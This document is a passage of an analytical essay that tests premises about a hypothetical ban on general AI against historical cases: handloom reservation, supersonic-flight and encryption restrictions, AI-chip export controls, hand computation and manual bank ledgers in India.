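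Parliament passed the bill that month, and it took effect a year later. The law reserved 22 types of textile for handlooms, a number the government cut to 11 in 1996, according to the Ministry of Textiles' *Report of sub-committee for the issue of amendment of definition of “Handloom”* (2013). It barred both powerlooms and mills from making the reserved textiles but left them free to make any others.

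The table shows each sector's percentage of Indian cloth production by area, calculated from official figures that Sabesh (2014) compiled in *Sector-wise Production of Cloth*.

| Year | Mills | Handlooms | Powerlooms and hosiery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–81 | 36 | 25 | 39 |
| 1985–86 | 21 | 24 | 55 |
| 1990–91 | 11 | 18 | 69 |
| 1995–96 | 6 | 23 | 70 |
| 2000–01 | 4 | 19 | 76 |
| 2005–06 | 3 | 12 | 83 |
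| 2012–13 | 4 | 11 | 84 |

The last column combines powerloom cloth with hosiery (knitted cloth) because officials counted them together until 1989. In 2012–13 powerlooms alone made 61 per cent of all cloth. From 1990–91 the rows add up to slightly less than 100 because the total includes some wool, silk and hand-spun cloth.

Powerlooms gained most of what the mills lost, but much of the change came before the 1985 law took effect, so reservation cannot have caused that part. The older limits on mills are a likelier cause, although the figures begin decades too late to show what happened when the government introduced them. The timing is also uncertain because recorded powerloom output rose by half in the year to 1985–86, which looks at least partly like a change in how officials counted.

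The hand weavers' output still grew, from 3.1 billion square metres of cloth in 1980–81 to a peak of 7.6 billion in 1997–98, and was 7 billion in 2012–13. Their share more than halved because total production grew fivefold. Reservation may well have helped them. Their output rose by 84 per cent between 1985–86 and the peak, and stopped growing soon after the government shortened the list. But the largest fall came in 2002–03, six years after that change, and there is no similar country without the law to compare with India.

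The third premise was false for cloth outside the list, because powerlooms could legally weave it cheaply. Any powerloom that wove cloth on the list was breaking the law and would count against the second premise, that the ban holds. Sabesh's totals combine the two kinds of cloth, so they cannot show how much the weavers lost to legal competition and how much to evasion.

People could weave, so the fourth premise was true, but there is little evidence for the fifth, that the response is to change people. The extra hand-woven cloth could have come from more weavers, longer hours or better methods, and production figures don't separate these causes. Business Standard's *Powerloom and Handloom Sectors* lists the government's other measures, which include a label for hand-woven goods, a brand, and legal protection for the regional names of 57 products. These three measures help weavers charge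 more for slow work but don't make them faster.

### Supersonic flight over the United States

For six months in 1964, military jets flew faster than sound over Oklahoma City, producing 1,253 sonic booms. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to know whether the public would tolerate the noise. BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) calls the experiment a major catalyst for the end of supersonic travel over the country. Congress stopped funding Boeing's planned supersonic airliner in 1971, and in 1973 the FAA prohibited civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission. The agency said it did not object to speed itself, but researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom.

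Supersonic flight can halve journey times. No legal aircraft could match that speed over land, and no amount of training lets a person travel at Mach 2, so the third premise was true and the fourth false. Passengers kept taking slower jets. Whether they dropped the task or passed it to another machine depends on how narrowly the task is defined. If it is to cross the country in half the time, they gave it up. If it is to get a lawyer from New York to Los Angeles for a meeting, an ordinary jet does it acceptably, and a telephone call sometimes makes the trip unnecessary. The same ambiguity would arise after an AI ban. A firm that lost instant contract review might find that it can wait a few days for the result.

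It is unclear how much of this the ban caused. Boeing's project had already lost its funding. Concorde, the European supersonic airliner, could still fly at full speed over the ocean, and did from 1976 to 2003, but no manufacturer built a successor even for ocean routes. That suggests too few travellers would pay for the speed, in which case the first premise would have failed without a ban. But the ban also closed a very large market that might have helped a manufacturer recover the cost of a new design.

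The government is now trying to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal it by 3 December that year. The agency missed the deadline and published a proposal on 2 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. In March the House had passed a bill that would require the change, and a Senate committee approved its own version in July.

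The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) would let aircraft exceed Mach 1 over land if the boom raised the air pressure at the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Operators would mostly rely on Mach cutoff, which means flying at a height and speed at which the atmosphere bends the shock wave away from the ground. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that Boom Supersonic demonstrated this with a test aircraft in 2025, and that NASA's experimental X-59, designed to make a softer thump, has reached Mach 1.4. The proposal alone would not start passenger service, because manufacturers also need noise standards for take-off and landing. The FAA aims to finish both sets of rules by mid-2027.

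After the ban, some engineers therefore worked on removing the reason for it, the sonic boom. The 1973 rule allowed for this, because the FAA could authorise test flights and expected that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground. The ban proposed in the Statement on Superintelligence is also conditional, so AI companies would have a reason to work on meeting its requirements for safety and public support. That work would compete with human improvement for money and talent. The aviation case suggests that meeting the requirements could take a very long time.

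### Two surveys of banned and abandoned technologies

Three cases are too few to show what usually happens after a prohibition. Two writers have collected many more, and they reach nearly opposite conclusions about whether societies can refuse a technology.

For *The Futility of Prohibition* (The Technium, 2006), the technology writer Kevin Kelly looked for every large-scale technology prohibition of the past thousand years. He found about 40 official bans on a specific technology by a nation, culture or religious group, leaving out bans by individuals or small localities. A few lasted for centuries, including those on ocean-going ships in Ming China and on silk reeling in Italy, but later bans tended to be shorter. Kelly concludes that prohibitions only postpone a technology, which survives elsewhere and eventually returns.

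Kelly may be right that bans are getting shorter, but the chart is weak evidence for it because it includes only bans that had ended. Suppose that in every period half of all bans last 10 years and half last 100. By 2006 all the bans that began in 1800 would have ended, and their average length would be 55 years. Of those that began in 1950, only the short ones would have ended, so the chart would show an average of 10 years. Bans would appear to be getting much shorter although nothing had changed. The chart also excludes the American bans on nuclear tests and overland supersonic flight, because both were still in force in 2006.

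The claim might also hold if a ban only postponed general AI. A ban that lasted fifty years and then collapsed would look futile in a history of the millennium, but it would cover most people's working lives. Kelly himself says it is much harder to judge whether bans are effective while they last.

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, collected cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built even though many had considered them promising or inevitable. His candidates include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons, a Soviet precursor of the internet, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered. He argues that people underestimate how common such restraint is because unbuilt technologies leave few records and historians remember the failures of arms control better than the successes. He is cautious about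 applying these cases to AI, which he thinks lacks many of the features that made earlier bans workable.

Maas's list includes a technology only if somebody held back from it, so it favours cases where restraint succeeded. Many entries also involve no prohibition. Some projects ended because they cost too much or because officials quarrelled. In one case, inventors in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed such mills. In another, the US military's research agency cut a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" in the early 1990s and moved the money to more applied computing, such as modelling nuclear explosions. Maas describes the collection as work in progress and says the reasons for restraint are often hard to establish.

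Kelly and Maas therefore disagree less than they appear to. If a technology is absent from one country for a century and then returns, Maas would count the absence as restraint and Kelly would count the return as futility. Both surveys include Japan's restrictions on guns, which lasted a century according to Kelly and 250 years according to Maas.

To assess the claim about human improvement, it would be useful to know the share of all prohibitions after which people took over the task and became better at it. Estimating it would require a researcher to list prohibitions regardless of outcome, include those still in force, record who or what did each task before and after, and compare the results with places that had no ban. Kelly recorded how long bans lasted and Maas recorded that people held back, but neither set out to record substitutes. The Japanese case might be a precedent for the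 claim if trained swordsmen took over work that guns had done, but its inclusion in both surveys does not show whether they did.

The nuclear, textile and aviation cases do not give a base rate either, because they were chosen as examples of work that went to another machine or stopped. Other cases would give a different impression. India's restrictions on computers in banks, for example, kept clerks at work. But the three cases do show that a prohibition can last for decades without creating much pressure to improve people, even when the government wants the task done or, as with Indian textiles, wants people to do it.

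## Export controls on computers, encryption and chips

An export control forbids the sale of a technology to certain countries or buyers, or requires the seller to get a licence first. The buyers still want the task done, so cases from computing mainly test the second premise (the ban holds) and the third (no permitted machine does the task at a bearable cost). An American chip smuggled into a Chinese data centre breaks the rule, so it counts against the second premise. Because the control binds the seller, a chip that a Chinese company designs for itself is legal in China and counts against the third.

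### India's Cray and the PARAM

In the mid-1980s India wanted to buy a Cray X-MP, an American supercomputer, to forecast the monsoon. American officials worried that Indian scientists could also use it to design nuclear weapons, and that its technology might reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier. India waited more than two years and was then offered a less powerful model than it had asked for, Reuters reported in March 1987. India took a limited version for its weather centre in New Delhi, and the United States kept that machine under its own security until 1994, according to India Environment Portal's *Fray over Cray*.

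India got one Cray supercomputer and nearly got another, though the usual account is that Washington refused to sell and India built its own computer instead. *Supercomputing in India* (Kuvelkar, 2019) gives that account on behalf of C-DAC, the government centre that built the Indian computer. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) describes the Cray that India didn't get, a $10 million X-MP that the company had finished for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. India pulled out in December 1992, after a two-year dispute over safeguards. *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers* (Halan, 1993) mentions an American proposal to station Cray staff at the institute to watch how the scientists used the machine.

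By then India had a substitute. Patnaik's *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East* gives the delays over the first Cray as the main motive for creating C-DAC, alongside a belief that India could develop the technology itself. The centre opened in August 1988 with a three-year budget of 375 million rupees, about $12 million. It had a prototype in barely two years and delivered the full machine, PARAM, in August 1991. Its engineers linked 256 small imported processors to share a calculation, a method that was cheaper than Cray's and was becoming more common in other countries too.

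PARAM's lead over the Cray depends on whether PARAM's speed is measured at its peak or on real work. Auerbach reports that the latest model, in early 1993, was 28 times as powerful as the Cray Bangalore had ordered. Halan gives that model a peak speed of 6 gigaflops (6 billion calculations a second), which implies about 210 megaflops for the Cray. But few programs can keep so many processors busy. The first PARAM had a theoretical peak of 1 gigaflops and managed 100 to 200 megaflops on real work, according to Patnaik, and 16 of the later model's main processors managed about the same. Even with perfect scaling, all 64 would have reached 400 to 800 megaflops, or two to four times the Cray's peak.

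According to Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993), PARAM cost 370 million rupees to develop, more than an advanced Cray, but C-DAC could then sell machines for about $350,000 each. Universities in Canada, Britain and Germany bought them. A Cray manager complained to Auerbach that the American government had created a competitor. Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against nuclear proliferation, thought the outcome justified the policy because it left India with a weaker machine than the best Crays.

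The embargo did create work for people. PARAM took more than 300 person-years, C-DAC grew from a small team to 200 scientists and engineers, and workshops trained over 200 more people to program the machine. All of them were learning to build or use computers, and none of the accounts describes forecasters learning to predict the monsoon without one. India also kept importing the most difficult parts. Computerworld's *india agency offers build to order supercomputer* describes later PARAMs that ran on processors from the American firms Sun and IBM. The Washington Post's *Made in America* (1998) reports that an American company shipped a supercomputer to the same institute in Bangalore in 1996.

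### Intel processors for Tianhe-2

In 2015 the United States tried to slow China's supercomputing, when China already had the world's fastest computer. That machine, Tianhe-2 in Guangzhou, ran on Intel processors at 33.9 petaflops (33.9 million gigaflops), and its operators were about to upgrade it with newer Intel processors. In February the Commerce Department restricted sales to the Guangzhou centre and three other Chinese institutions, saying it believed their supercomputers were used for nuclear weapons work. Intel applied for a licence and did not get one.

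Sixteen months later another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the world ranking at 93 petaflops. All 40,960 of its processors used a Chinese design. The project was already well under way before the refusal, although people often present TaihuLight as China's answer to it. A new processor takes years to design, and an earlier one from the same family had powered a Chinese supercomputer in 2011. The refusal made the project look wiser and may have brought it more money.

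Tianhe-2 is a better test. Its designers at a Chinese military university developed their own accelerator chip to replace Intel's, and the rebuilt machine appeared in the ranking at 61.4 petaflops in June 2018. The Intel upgrade had been due in 2015, so the refusal probably delayed the machine's improvement by two or three years.

TaihuLight was also less of an advance than its ranking suggests. The ranking is based on a test that mainly measures arithmetic speed. On a second test, which depends more on moving data in and out of memory, TaihuLight reached 0.37 petaflops in 2016, while the older Tianhe-2, which used American processors, reached 0.58. Tianhe-2 was therefore still faster for some scientific work.

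### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition. Companies could easily export ordinary software only if its keys were at most 40 bits long, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys. Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for most foreigners. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the foreign version in eight days by trying keys on about 120 workstations. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would have taken him 2^88 times as long.

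Foreigners who wanted strong encryption had several ways to get it. The German company Brokat sold banks an add-on that strengthened browsers' weak encryption. The export control covered software but not printed books, so supporters of the American program PGP published its source code on paper and mailed it to Europe. More than 70 volunteers there spent over 1,000 hours in 1997 scanning and correcting about 6,000 pages. This is a rare example of an export control that led people to do a machine's task, although the task was copying the program and they did it only once.

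Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in 1999, 149 more than a survey had found 18 months earlier. At least 167 used strong encryption. The count can't be used to work out how many would have existed without the controls, since online shopping was growing everywhere and would have created demand anyway. But it did show that foreign buyers had plenty to choose from. American software companies made this argument in Washington, and in January 2000 the government let them export products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single review.

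The controls had some effect while they lasted. Most people never change their browser settings, so millions of foreigners used weak encryption for years without knowing it. Some servers still accepted the weak export keys in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could exploit them. But for anyone who cared about strong encryption, the second and third premises were false. The fourth was also false, because nobody can encrypt a card payment by hand fast enough for an online purchase.

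### Six changes to the rules on AI chips

The controls on AI chips are the largest test of this kind and the closest in subject to a ban on general AI. AI developers train and run their models on thousands of specialised chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs. In October 2022 the Biden administration barred exports of the best of these chips to China. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) traces the rules from then to the first reversals under President Trump, and *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) covers the later ones.

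| Date | Change | Best Nvidia chip that China could buy |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence needed for the A100 and H100 | A800, then H800 |
| October 2023 | Wider limits end sales of the A800 and H800 | H20 |
| April 2025 | Government halts sales of the H20 | None of these |
| July 2025 | Government allows the H20 again, soon with a 15 per cent fee | H20 |
| January 2026 | Government considers H200 licences case by case, with a 25 per cent tariff | H200, for approved buyers |
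| November 2026 | New licences for sales to five other countries | H200 on paper, but Nvidia has stopped shipping it |

An even broader rule from January 2025 would have capped sales to most of the world, but the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply.

The first two rows show how a seller can design around a threshold. The 2022 rule scored a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scored 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800. But the rule applied only to chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia cut the A100's connection speed to 400 gigabytes a second, left its computing speed unchanged, and sold the result in China as the A800. The 2023 rule closed this loophole by dropping the connection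 test. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368, while the H200 scores nearly seven times as much.

### How Chinese companies responded

Some companies got more out of the chips they could buy. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days with all of them running. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the training cost $5.6 million. Meta had used 30.8 million chip-hours, about eleven times as many, to train the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model on the better H100. DeepSeek's engineers did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less work than 16-bit ones, and activated only about a twentieth of the model for each word fragment. They also reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for managing data traffic, partly because Nvidia had slowed the connections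 between chips to comply with the 2022 rule.

That last measure is a direct response to the control. The others save money on any chip, so DeepSeek might well have adopted them without the control. The figures also cover only the final training run, not salaries, experiments or the purchase of the chips. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of that generation. V3 is still evidence against the third premise, because its developers used chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the control and produced a model that competed with the leading American ones of the time.

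The Chinese electronics company Huawei offered a domestic chip, the Ascend 910C. It was slower than Nvidia's best, so Huawei connected 384 of them in a system called CloudMatrix. Huawei introduced the system in April 2025, two and a half years after the first control. SemiAnalysis estimated that it could do about 1.7 times as many calculations a second as Nvidia's leading 72-chip system but drew about 3.9 times the power, or 2.3 times as much energy per calculation. The extra power use is manageable in a country with plenty of electricity. Not all of the work was domestic, though. In 2024 analysts at TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's AI chips and found a processor that TSMC had made in Taiwan, despite American rules meant to prevent this.

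Other companies rented chips they could not legally buy. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains that a Chinese company could still pay for time on an advanced Nvidia processor in another country. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the committee's chair, Tim Scott, names Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand as places where Chinese developers do this. While renting was legal, a rented chip was in effect the best machine these companies were permitted to use.

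The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. The wide range suggests that people outside the trade know little about its size.

### The position in December 2026

For years Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, maintained that nobody was diverting the company's best chips to China. He first publicly acknowledged smuggling on 3 December 2026, when he told the Senate committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. Huang said that he learned in 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed, that the company later resisted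 Nvidia's attempts to check some of its chips, and that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang said Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is still investigating.

So the second premise has been at least partly false for these controls, but Huang did not say how many chips were smuggled. The number matters because a few hundred thousand would supply several leading developers, whereas a few thousand would only be a nuisance to the US government.

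The Commerce Department acted against renting two and a half weeks before the hearing. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes a rule of 16 November meant to stop companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries from training advanced models on American chips elsewhere. Data centres and exporters must find out who owns or controls their customers. Sellers also need new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with sales in progress have 90 days to get a licence, so the rule's effect won't be visible until well into 2027.

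While it tightened that route, the government had also been approving sales of AI chips to China. Companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and officials approved more than 879,000, about a quarter, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved buyers include Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the head of the licensing bureau had pressed staff to hurry.

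U.S. approval to sell AI chips to China does not mean that the chips are delivered. EconoTimes notes in *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) that the records mark these chips as approved but not shipped. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible. Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason.

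By then, the obstacle to chip sales was largely the Chinese government. AsiaOne reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports, although several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. China's government wants its companies to depend less on American technology, so it has been limiting their purchases of chips that the American government was willing to let them buy.

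Neither country's policy looks settled. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that further limits on older Nvidia chips were unnecessary, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). But Congress is considering additional ones.

### Did the chip controls work?

People who think so can cite DeepSeek itself. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. A year later, DeepSeek conceded in its report on a newer model, V3.2, that the model had less knowledge of the world than the leading American ones because it had been trained with less computing. The applications for 3.4 million chips also suggest that Huawei was not meeting demand, though exporters may ask for more than they expect to sell. Renting and smuggling took money and effort,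 and Chinese companies would hardly have bothered if domestic chips had been as good.

The opposite case is that the controls gave Huawei a market. Before 2022, Chinese developers had little reason to buy an inferior chip and rewrite their software to run on it. The controls forced them to consider doing so, and Huawei could spend the revenue on better designs. There is evidence of this effect elsewhere. Laura Alfaro and colleagues found in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (2025) that after China restricted exports of rare earths, metals needed for electronics and magnets, around 2010, invention rose outside China in the industries that used them most. The theory of directed technical change predicts this pattern when a scarce input is hard to replace.

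The clearest causal evidence on the American controls concerns the sellers. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Matteo Crosignani and colleagues compared American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls with similar companies whose customers did not. The affected suppliers were more likely to stop selling to Chinese customers, including some the controls didn't cover, and did not find replacements in other countries. Together they lost about $130 billion in market value. The effects on China are harder to measure. Beijing was subsidising its chip industry years before 2022, so a later rise in Chinese investment or patents can't simply be attributed to the controls.

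Both sides could be right about different periods. A control can hold back this year's models and also encourage the development of a rival chip that makes the control useless in five years. Either way, China responded by finding or building machines, or making better use of them. DeepSeek's engineers surely became more skilled, as C-DAC's had, but they used that skill to make up for the restricted hardware. A company in Shanghai that wanted contracts reviewed could go on using AI.

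### Calculating an atomic bomb by hand

In at least one case, people did take over the calculations. China's nuclear weapons programme began with Soviet help and under a Western trade embargo. In 1959 the Soviet Union withdrew its promise of a sample bomb, and by August 1960 its last advisers had left. A group of young theorists in Beijing under the physicist Deng Jiaxian had to work out without them how the explosives would compress the bomb's core. They used slide rules, abacuses and desk calculators, some of them hand-cranked.

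One of their results, for a pressure inside the bomb, disagreed with a figure that a Soviet adviser had mentioned. They did the calculation nine times in all, working in shifts around the clock for roughly a year. In 1961 another physicist, Zhou Guangzhao, settled the matter with a theoretical argument that the Soviet figure was impossible. The programme then relied increasingly on electronic computers. It tested its first bomb in October 1964, and in 1965 its scientists used a computer in Shanghai to work out the design of a hydrogen bomb.

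The fourth premise was true that year, because people did a task for which they could not get enough machine time. The fifth is more doubtful. The group mostly took on recent graduates and organised them into shifts. They learned better numerical methods, but nobody tried to turn them into permanent replacements for a computer. In 1959 China had already built a computer from Soviet plans that could do about 10,000 operations a second. If a person with a desk calculator does one operation every ten seconds, an hour on that computer equals 100,000 hours of human work, or about 50 years in an ordinary job. Anyone comparing the two would have spent additional money on computers.

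By the same calculation, eight billion people working without sleep on desk calculators would need more than 100 million years to perform the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek's V3. But a lawyer can review a contract without reproducing an AI's arithmetic, so hand computation is a poor guide to whether people could do general AI's work. Its history does show that an embargoed government was willing to rely on people only briefly when it could get a machine.

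### Why a worldwide ban would be different

In all these cases the technology stayed legal somewhere, and most of the substitutes depended on that. C-DAC imported its processors, and European volunteers scanned an American program. Smugglers could divert Nvidia's chips because TSMC was still making them by the million for other customers. Under a worldwide ban on general AI, there would be no legal producer to divert from, although narrow AI would still need chips and those already in data centres would remain.

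Governments would also act differently under a worldwide ban. India's government paid for PARAM and China's supports Huawei because each wanted a technology its rivals had. If both governments meant to enforce a worldwide ban, they would prosecute people who built a substitute. They would also have less reason to want one, as long as they believed their rivals were complying. Export controls therefore probably make the second and third premises look weaker than they would be under such a ban.

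Some of the evidence from export controls still applies to a ban on general AI. A worldwide limit on the computing used for training would leave developers free to do more with less, as DeepSeek did. A worldwide ban is also harder to agree on than an export control, which a single country can impose if it dominates the supply. The United States could cut off H100 exports to China by itself, but it would have needed Beijing's help to stop Huawei from designing a replacement, and Beijing supported Huawei.

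## Restrictions on machines that created work for people

China's bomb theorists did a computer's work for about a year and then relied increasingly on real computers. Some domestic restrictions have kept people doing a machine's job for much longer. American relief workers computed mathematical tables with pencils, Indian clerks kept bank ledgers by hand, and attendants in New Jersey still fill every motorist's tank. A treaty on landmines requires a soldier to fire a weapon that a tripwire used to set off. These cases test the fourth premise, that people can do the task instead, and give some idea of the cost and quality of their work. They also bear on the fifth, because employers could have made people better at the task instead of hiring more people or rearranging the work.

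### Mathematical tables by hand

Before electronic computers, scientists and engineers saved themselves a lot of arithmetic by looking up logarithms and other functions in printed tables, which people had to calculate. In 1938 the Works Progress Administration (WPA), which created jobs for the unemployed during the Depression, started the Mathematical Tables Project in New York to produce such tables. At its peak the project employed about 450 human computers, making it the largest computing organisation in the world, according to *Prehistory*, an account by NIST, the government institute whose predecessor sponsored the work.

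The project was restricted in how it could spend money, but no rule seems to have forbidden it to use machines. President Roosevelt had announced in 1935 that a considerable share of spending on work relief should go into wages, so the WPA paid the human computers. The sponsor, then called the National Bureau of Standards, paid for equipment and obtained only a few adding machines, all second-hand and most in need of refurbishing. The project's leaders kept them for working out starting values and checking results, while almost everyone else worked by hand. An ordinary employer who wanted the same tables could have bought desk calculators, so the third premise, that no permitted machine does the task at a bearable cost, was true only because of who was paying.

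Few of the workers had studied mathematics, and many did not know how to handle negative numbers. Gertrude Blanch, who had a doctorate in mathematics and had spent years as an office manager, led the committee that broke each calculation into steps they could manage. The method of differences, a standard technique for making tables, shows how simple the steps can be. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 differ by 3, 5, 7 and 9, and those differences go up by 2 each time. A worker can therefore add 2 to 9 to get 11, add 11 to 25 to get 36, and continue the table of squares without multiplying. The differences of a logarithm never become constant, but over a short range they are close enough to constant that a mathematician can supply accurate values at intervals and leave other people to fill the gaps by addition.

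Blanch's committee divided the workers by operation. Most only added, fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and one or two did division. They wrote positive numbers in black pencil and negative numbers in red. A sign on the wall told the adders that black and black make black, and red and red make red. If a sum mixed the two colours, the adders passed the sheet to another group, which did the subtraction, so nobody had to learn what a negative number was. Rankin's *Remembering the Women of the Mathematical Tables Project* describes how workers checked one another's results on printed worksheets, then supervisors checked them, and finally Blanch did.

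The results were very accurate, although many scientists had expected little from people on relief. The project produced 37 volumes of tables. According to a history by the US National Security Agency, the quality of the work kept the group together after the WPA closed. Some of the human computers joined a Navy office, and others went to a wartime research agency. During the war the group calculated navigation tables, ballistics and, without knowing their purpose, some figures for the Manhattan Project.

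So the fourth premise was true of table-making, at least with enough expert direction. The Mathematical Association of America puts the staff at 12 mathematicians and 450 human computers, or about 38 computers per mathematician. Cost is harder to judge because the WPA would have wanted to pay these people for something anyway. Unlike a commercial firm, it could treat their wages as a benefit.

Blanch did select among the workers she already had, watching how they coped with addition and moving the better ones on to harder operations. Workers also gained a record of employment, and Ida Rhodes, a mathematician who helped run the project, thought its greatest success was that they regained their self-respect. But Blanch had designed the system so that hardly anyone needed to get better at mathematics.

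Her design also made the workers easy to replace, because a calculation already reduced to additions, fixed rules and checks is close to being a computer program. The Navy kept funding the project after the war, but automatic computers were increasingly replacing human ones. Rhodes moved to electronic computers herself and wrote programming instructions for the UNIVAC, one of the first on the market. If employers responded to a ban on general AI by cutting legal work or accounting into steps this small, they would also be defining the work precisely enough for narrow AI to take it over.

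### Ledgers in Indian banks

Indian banks did without machines on a far larger scale. In 1983 the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, asked a committee under its deputy governor, C. Rangarajan, to plan how banks should mechanise. The resulting *Report of the Committee on Mechanisation in Banking Industry* (1984) described the industry as having been "completely insulated from mechanisation". Only the State Bank of India had used even simple mechanical aids on a large scale.

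The limits on computers in Indian banks came from the unions rather than from law. In 1966 the banks' association and a bank employees' union agreed that banks could use accounting machines and cash registers for certain listed tasks. But each function needed its own agreement, and the unions resisted because they expected machines to eliminate jobs. Of the roughly 100 computers installed in India between 1967 and 1971, only two went to banks. Still, a minister said in the Parliament of India's *Written Answers* (1984) that several banks were hiring time on other companies' computers to do their payrolls and balance sheets.

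Bank staff nearly trebled during the 1970s, but the number of branches grew even faster, so the rise in staff does not by itself show that keeping the machines out created several hundred thousand jobs.

| | 1969 | 1980 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank staff | 220,000 | 594,000 | 2.7 times |
| Branches | about 9,000 | about 32,000 | 3.6 times |
| Staff per branch | 24 | 19 | down by about a quarter |

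The committee gives branch numbers for 1969 and 1983 (about 45,700), so the 1980 figure is an estimate that assumes steady growth between those years. The number of branches grew because the government nationalised 14 large banks in 1969 and pushed them to open branches in places that had none and to lend to poorer borrowers. The banks would have had to hire many people for this with or without machines. Some of the 374,000 extra employees presumably did work that machines would otherwise have done, but nobody can tell how many, because there was no similar set of Indian banks that mechanised freely to compare them with. The Labor Department's claim that excluding the braceros had created jobs had the same weakness.

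The quality of the work suffered. More than a third of branches were seriously late in balancing their books, which means checking that entries in different ledgers agree. Final figures for the weekly return that mattered most for checking that banks were obeying the law arrived four to six months late. In the Parliament of India's *Bank Frauds* (1983), the deputy finance minister said he had made surprise visits and found branches that had not reconciled their accounts with other banks since 1973. Reported frauds rose from 1,594 in 1980 to 2,065 in 1982, though he attributed the recent increase to better inspection.

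The committee, whose job was to plan for machines, largely blamed these problems on the lack of machines, but its report contains at least two other explanations. After 1969 the government and the central bank demanded far more information, and by the early 1980s each branch was filling in about 1,300 returns a year, or more than four every working day. An inquiry set up in 1977 had also concluded that the banks' procedures were sound but that managers did not supervise them properly.

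The few computers in use had not helped much either. Banks used them mainly to match transactions between branches, but clerks still prepared the data and followed up the mismatches by hand, so the matching began six months to two years late. The clerks could evidently run a bank, since they handled at least five times as many loan accounts as before with less than three times the staff, but they couldn't also produce the statistics that the government wanted on time. The fourth premise was therefore true of running a bank but mostly false of producing the statistics.

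The committee wrote that the supply of trained staff was "under considerable strain". Banks were recruiting staff faster than they could train them. The official inquiries of the period recommended machines, simpler record-keeping and closer supervision, but a decade of falling behind led to no comparable plan for more capable clerks.

The unions gave way gradually. In 1981 an industrial tribunal let the central bank use computers, provided they displaced no more than a tenth of its staff. On 8 September 1983, 58 banks and three unions signed an agreement that allowed electronic ledger machines in towns and cities, and computers for listed purposes such as clearing cheques.

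Progress was slow even then. Rangarajan (1993), in *Growth of Computerisation in the Banking Industry*, reported 6,249 ledger machines in 2,303 branches, equal to about one in twenty of the branches open ten years earlier. Banks had picked only 28 branches to computerise completely. Rangarajan, by then governor of the central bank, promised that the programme would not reduce employment. A second committee had advised starting with 2,000 to 2,500 busy branches, which handled about half of all transactions, so most small branches were going to stay manual for years. Union resistance was therefore not the only reason clerks still kept ledgers by hand. Large job cuts came much later, when about 100,000 employees of state-owned banks took voluntary retirement in 2000 and 2001.

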